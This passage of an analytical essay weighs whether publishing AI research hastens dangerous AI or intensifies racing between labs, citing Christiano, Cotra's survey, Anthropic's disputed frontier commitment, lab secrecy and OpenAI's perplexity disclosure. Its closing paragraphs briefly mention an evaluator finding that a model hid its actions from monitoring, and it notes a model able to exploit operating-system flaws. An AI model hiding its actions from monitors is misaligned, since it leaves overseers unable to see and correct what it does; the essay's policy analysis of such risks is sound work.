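Release dates are the easiest of these to observe but the least useful, because earlier launches fit both arguments. Rushing out a finished model fits the race argument, but it doesn't bring any new capability closer. Distinguishing a race from faster progress would require knowing how long companies test their models and how they divide their staff and chips, which they rarely disclose.

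The remedies for a race and for advanced AI arriving sooner can conflict. If the leader alone slows its research, it delays dangerous systems only until the follower catches up, and by then it has lost the lead it could have used for safety work. If a government protects the leader's lead instead, the leader may carry on as fast as before. Rules that bind every developer can address both problems, but only if they limit the pace of research as well as set a standard of care. A rule that only required three months of testing would do little to slow research.

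### Who gets the method

Suppose the leading developer is on course to build a dangerous system in month 12, and its only rival is on course to build one in month 16. Someone then finds a method that saves three months for any developer who uses it, which is roughly the time saved by doubling efficiency at G = 15.

| Who uses the method | Leader's system | Follower's system | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
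| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months |
| Leader only | Month 9 | Month 16 | 7 months |
| Follower only | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Both | Month 9 | Month 13 | 4 months |

If the leader found the method, it will use the method whether or not it publishes. If it publishes, the first dangerous system still arrives in month 9, but the lead shrinks from seven months to four. Someone who cares about the lead therefore has a strong reason to object to publication, while someone who cares only about when that system arrives has little reason to, except that rivals might improve the method and share their improvements.

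The advice reverses for a follower. If it publishes, the leader gains three months, so the first dangerous system arrives in month 9 instead of month 12, but the lead grows from one month to four. The timeline argument now counts against publication and the race argument for it, as the race argument did in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

This conflict depends on what the leader does with its lead. Suppose it holds back its system for safety work until just before the follower is ready. If the leader found the method, it can wait until month 16 by keeping quiet but only until month 13 if it publishes, so both arguments count against publication. If the follower found the method, the leader can wait until month 13 whether or not the follower publishes. Publication then doesn't make the release any earlier, and it gives the leader four months to work on a finished system instead of one. For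 people who trust the leader to use its lead this way, the two arguments should therefore mostly agree.

A follower's paper may also contain nothing new to the leader. When DeepSeek published R1's training method, OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for four months. Such a paper mainly helps other followers, so it hardly changes when the first dangerous system arrives. But the usual race-based defence of a follower's publication, that it restores the leader's advantage, also fails. How much harm the paper does depends on whether the developers it helps are close enough to the front, or reckless enough, to worry the leader.

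The objection about timelines is clearest when an academic group publishes an efficiency gain. The group has no large model to train, so without publication nobody would have used the method until somebody else found it. Publishing moves the first dangerous system from month 12 to month 9 but leaves the lead at four months. One LessWrong commenter strongly opposed publishing any method that drastically cut the compute needed for a given capability or made AI much better at planning and acting over long periods, because they thought the lack of such abilities was keeping the world safe from many dangers. That reason applies even if no company ever cuts its testing.

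The group could also share its method with the leader alone. This would bring the first dangerous system forward to month 9, just as publication would, but the lead would grow to seven months. Someone who makes the race argument might therefore prefer this to either publishing the method or keeping it secret, provided the leader would use the extra months for safety. Someone who makes the timeline argument would see almost no difference between sharing the method with the leader and publishing it.

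A company that releases a product but keeps the method secret doesn't directly change any of the dates in the table. On the timeline argument, it has already done most of what anyone could ask, although some of the method will gradually leak out. On the race argument, secrecy achieves much less, because rivals react to the product itself, as OpenAI did to Gemini 3. Secrecy still preserves more of the company's lead than publication would, so the company may have more room to be careful even if it provokes its rivals.

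Anthropic took a middle course in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners. It did so because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. Two days later, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a product with advanced cyber skills for selected partners. OpenAI must have started that work before the announcement, so the timing is not evidence that it was reacting to Anthropic. A restricted release makes it harder for rivals to copy a model through its outputs, but they still learn from the announcement how far the company has got.

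### Publishing how capable a system is

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that evaluators should publish more about what AI systems can do. METR, then called ARC Evals, had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested. Christiano wanted it to share much more eventually, even details of agent design that slightly improved on the state of the art, where they were hard to separate from the results.

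He thought people who underestimate AI are more likely to let it cause a disaster. A company that doesn't realise how much harm a thief could do with its model will spend too little on security. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments will respond late if nobody shows them what AI can do.

Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20 per cent, for example, then by that guess acceleration would raise it by 2 to 4 per cent.

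Christiano had several reasons for thinking the harm would be so small. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published tests mainly inform outsiders. The developers most eager to speed up were already short of compute, money and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would not make them much faster. He also expected clawback to undo part of any speed-up. He had encouraged METR to do this work, and he acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his arguments supported the same conclusion. He replied that he had supported the work because he already believed those arguments.

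One case roughly fits his low estimate. OpenAI described some of METR's tests in the GPT-4 system card, and a participant in a forum discussion thought the tests might have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal on its own. Other people were already building similar tools, so the participant guessed that the tests had made no more than a few weeks' difference. This is also a guess, but it is about a tool that was actually built.

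According to the race argument, evaluators can both help and harm by publishing scores, because developers can see from the scores that a contest is close, but a rival can also find it harder to get ahead in secret.

Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the research group Orthogonal, suspects that telling people how powerful AI is does more harm than good. Some will be frightened, but others will decide to build it, and a single capable builder could be enough to kill everyone. If nobody publicises AI's power, most people who know about it will have worked it out for themselves, and Leake expects them to be more reasonable. This argument is closer to the race argument than to the timeline argument, because it is mainly about the number of developers and how careful they are. It was more persuasive before ChatGPT. By late 2026, few investors or officials can still need an evaluator to tell them that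 AI is powerful, though they may need one to tell them how dangerous a particular model is.

### What safety researchers thought of the risk

Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, asked 47 experienced people who work on AI safety whether a planned funding programme would do more good than harm. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, was about to invite proposals for better measurements of what language models can do in practice. Cotra expected these measurements to bring superhuman AI sooner, by attracting investment or by helping researchers improve their models. She thought the benefits were greater, but she didn't want to act on that view if most informed people rejected it.

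Thirty of the 47 people asked replied. Eleven thought the programme was positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if the other 17 had all been opposed, the 25 in favour would still have been a majority. That majority was less secure than it looks, because 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

Cotra chose whom to survey, though she tried to include people from universities, AI companies, policy work and MIRI. She was married to Christiano, so she barred METR from applying for the money. Her email mentioned shorter timelines as a harm but did not mention that competing developers might take less care. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that safety researchers in 2023 would accept some acceleration in return for better measurements, but little evidence of what they thought about racing.

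Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the four who had no idea, doubted that the benefit was as large as Christiano estimated. He thought capability tests could easily give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities. If he is right, the harm in Christiano's comparison could outweigh the benefit even if the acceleration is small, because there is almost no benefit.

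Events since then count partly against Soares, because OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can respond to a sign of danger. But OpenAI didn't need anyone to publish its early evidence about Astra, and it soon resumed training, so Soares could still be right about the longer term.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned towards supporting the funding but didn't want it spent on research that would itself make agents better. He thought a $5 million training run on many game environments would be bad, while smaller projects that adapted existing models for less than $1 million were probably good. This distinction has little to do with what researchers publish, because an evaluator can also speed up AI by building the capability it wants to measure.

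### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable, as many people believe happened with RLHF. In 2023, Anthropic classified its work by purpose and counted RLHF as safety research, under the heading "alignment capabilities". It argued that later safety methods would have been impossible without RLHF, and that developers might invest more in safety if they saw that safety work made their models more valuable. But the timeline argument is about effects, and a method that everyone can use to build better products brings advanced AI closer, whatever its purpose.

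*Request*, a post that calls pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social", asks people to stop doing so deliberately and for its own sake, but makes an exception for capability gains that are a regrettable side effect of alignment research. Another post on LessWrong makes no such exception. It urges alignment researchers to share their ideas only in private with people they trust, including ideas about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The post argues that far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that they have more money, so they will usually gain more from anything researchers publish.

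A commenter answered this with a calculation. If capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one, AI would advance less than 10 per cent faster even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work. Publishing safety research must normally speed up AI by less than that. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, their own work might go at half the speed.

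In the same example, suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away, and silence among safety researchers would delay it by the full 10 per cent, to month 66. At half speed, they would do 33 months' worth of work before it arrived, compared with 60 if they kept publishing. Silence would let them do more work only if it slowed them by less than about 9 per cent.

The calculation uses averages, so it could fail if safety researchers occasionally find something of exceptional value to capabilities. RLHF is the obvious candidate. The same commenter doubted that RLHF was an exception, but thought it plausible that people who cared about safety had brought advanced AI closer by doing capabilities research directly. The post also argued that alignment needs more steps that researchers must take in sequence. If so, they have more reason to want extra time, but waiting longer to hear about each previous step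 would also hold them back more.

Others replied that useful ideas are harder to find than the post assumed. Researchers ignore most new ideas until experiments show that they work, so a safety researcher's passing thought about training is unlikely to change what a large company does. One commenter suggested a workable rule that someone who thinks of a way to make training cheaper, and then runs experiments to confirm it, has started doing capabilities research and should reconsider publishing. Ordinary safety work seldom goes that far by accident.

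The race argument gives safety researchers more reason to publish. A careless rival can cause a disaster that harms everyone, so a careful developer gains when its rivals adopt a better safety method. The exception is a method that also helps a follower catch up. In the example with two developers, if such a method saved the follower three months and the leader already had it, the lead would fall from seven months to four. Publishing the method would then help only if it made the follower's system safer by enough to make up for the shorter lead.

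Companies already keep some safety research private for competitive reasons. Tan, in *Writing*, suggested in May 2026 that laboratories probably have alignment findings they can never publish because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models. He thought this might explain why Anthropic had given so little detail about how it shapes Claude's motivations. If he is right, silence is already doing some of the harm to safety research that the commenter warned about, even though safety researchers didn't choose it.

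### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

When Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, it gave a reason about timelines. The policy suited that reason because Anthropic was then behind OpenAI. As the example shows, if a follower keeps a method secret, the leader can't use it, so the first dangerous system comes no sooner unless the follower overtakes the leader. Now that Anthropic is close to the front, it can use its own methods to build such a system, so secrecy does less to delay that system and more to protect any lead Anthropic has. The main justification for the same policy has therefore shifted from the timeline argument to the race argument.

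People still disagree about whether Anthropic also promised not to push the frontier forward. After it released Claude 3 in March 2024, forum users reported that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has funded AI safety research, had understood from Amodei that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Another user described a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left a similar impression. In that account, Anthropic would build frontier models and do safety research on them, but release only its second-best models and wait for someone else to move first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted this description.

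An Anthropic employee replied that he had never understood the strategy that way, even before he joined. He remembered a vaguer idea that the company would think carefully about when to release models. Nobody in the discussion produced a written promise. Anthropic later told someone who asked that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably more advanced than other models when it was released. The most likely interpretation is that Anthropic let several people believe in a commitment that it never formally made.

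The policy those people described, building frontier models in private, would have addressed the concern about a race far better than the concern about advanced AI coming sooner. A company that follows it does not provoke its rivals, but its work still brings advanced AI closer.

Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy included another precaution against racing. It set safeguards according to how much danger a model added, and the company could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to equally dangerous ones from its competitors. The stated aim was to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, allows the company to adjust its requirements after a rival's release.

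### Open weights from followers

DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers of open-weights models have taken nearly the opposite approach to Anthropic's. Since they are mostly followers, how to judge their papers depends, as with R1, on whether the leaders already know the methods. Releasing weights also lets outsiders remove a model's safeguards. Neither argument covers this risk of misuse, because it exists even if publication changes neither when advanced AI arrives nor how far ahead the leaders are. Publishing a method without weights would avoid that risk and could have nearly the same effect on timelines.

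Chinese developers can have commercial reasons to give their models away, whatever they believe about AI risk. A company some months behind may find it hard to charge much for access to its model, but it can win users by releasing it for free.

### Secrecy for commercial reasons

In 2023 Google decided that its researchers could release AI papers only after the company had used the findings in products, partly because it feared its earlier papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google also began turning papers into products faster. The delay in publishing kept methods from rivals for a while, but someone worried about timelines or safety would probably not have wanted the faster products.

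Google DeepMind later introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

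A six-month embargo on a method that doubles efficiency could put Google up to three months further ahead while it lasted, assuming that no rival found the method, but it would not delay Google's own systems. The race argument therefore supports the embargo only if Google leads and uses the extra months for safety, and the timeline argument gives it much less support. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports a prediction that the restrictions will stifle AI innovation. People who make the timeline argument would count that as a benefit, but its size depends on how much others would have built on the papers.

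The other research a company withholds is one sign of its motive. A company concerned about safety would have little reason to suppress evidence that its own model performs badly. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former DeepMind researchers said the company was reluctant to publish papers that showed Gemini in a bad light, and that it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such papers help outsiders judge the risks but give rivals little help in building a better model, so on Christiano's reasoning they are among the best things a laboratory can publish.

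Motives are harder to separate when a company restricts access to a dangerous model. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon at first to selected cybersecurity workers, who could use it for defence before attackers had it. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) points out that limited access also protects a company from copying. OpenAI had just broken up an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed the attempt in part to people linked to Moonshot AI. Anthropic may have had a third reason to restrict Mythos, since the model was expensive to run and the company was short of computing power. iPress reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, expected compute, economics, competition and safety all to keep the best models out of public view.

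A restriction can reduce risk even if a company adopts it for commercial reasons, but the motive helps predict when the company will lift it. A company that keeps a method secret to protect its sales will publish the method once it stops being valuable, or sell a product based on it as soon as customers want one. Either may happen at a bad time for safety.

OpenAI has also given a safety reason for secrecy. In 2023 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because it made no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI. He was talking mainly about who would end up with a powerful system, and he didn't say there whether openness would bring AGI sooner or make developers less careful.

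Developers of the most advanced AI models now commonly keep their training secret. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, and that their developers disclosed little about how they had trained them.

### OpenAI's disclosure of November 2026

OpenAI's recent practice comes closer to that of an evaluator. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published internal figures that most laboratories treat as trade secrets, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures show how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining alone, measured as log-perplexity, where lower is better. On a fixed sample of company code that the models had not seen in training, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and roughly 0.76 at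 a recent milestone, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Competitors can use these figures to see how far ahead or behind they are without learning how OpenAI achieved its results.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but considered shared safety measures more urgent. According to Mint's *Explained*, he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Such limits would address both arguments, because they would slow research and apply to a company's rivals too.

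A limit on perplexity would also handle efficiency gains better than a limit on compute. If somebody published another optimizer as good as Muon, a developer could build a more capable model without using more compute, but the improvement would still show up in the model's perplexity. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

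A limit on perplexity alone would not capture every gain in capability. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity, so publishing a better reasoning method would still bring dangerous systems closer. Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies, which train on different data and test on different samples. So far, only OpenAI has followed the rule's disclosure requirement. No other laboratory has released comparable figures, and nobody has agreed to a limit.

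RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want some control over independent evaluators' reports because they fear that trade secrets will reach competitors. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though it says they choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes only confidential information, but it also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack before publication. The researchers said their main findings remained.

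In an open letter, more than 200 researchers have demanded full independence for evaluators and protection from retaliation. This is difficult for companies because what they regard as a trade secret is often also information about a risk. For instance, an evaluator who reports that a model hid its actions from monitoring may have to explain how the monitoring works. Someone who makes the race argument could let a company cut a training method from such a report, since that protects its lead, but would have no reason to let it soften the finding.
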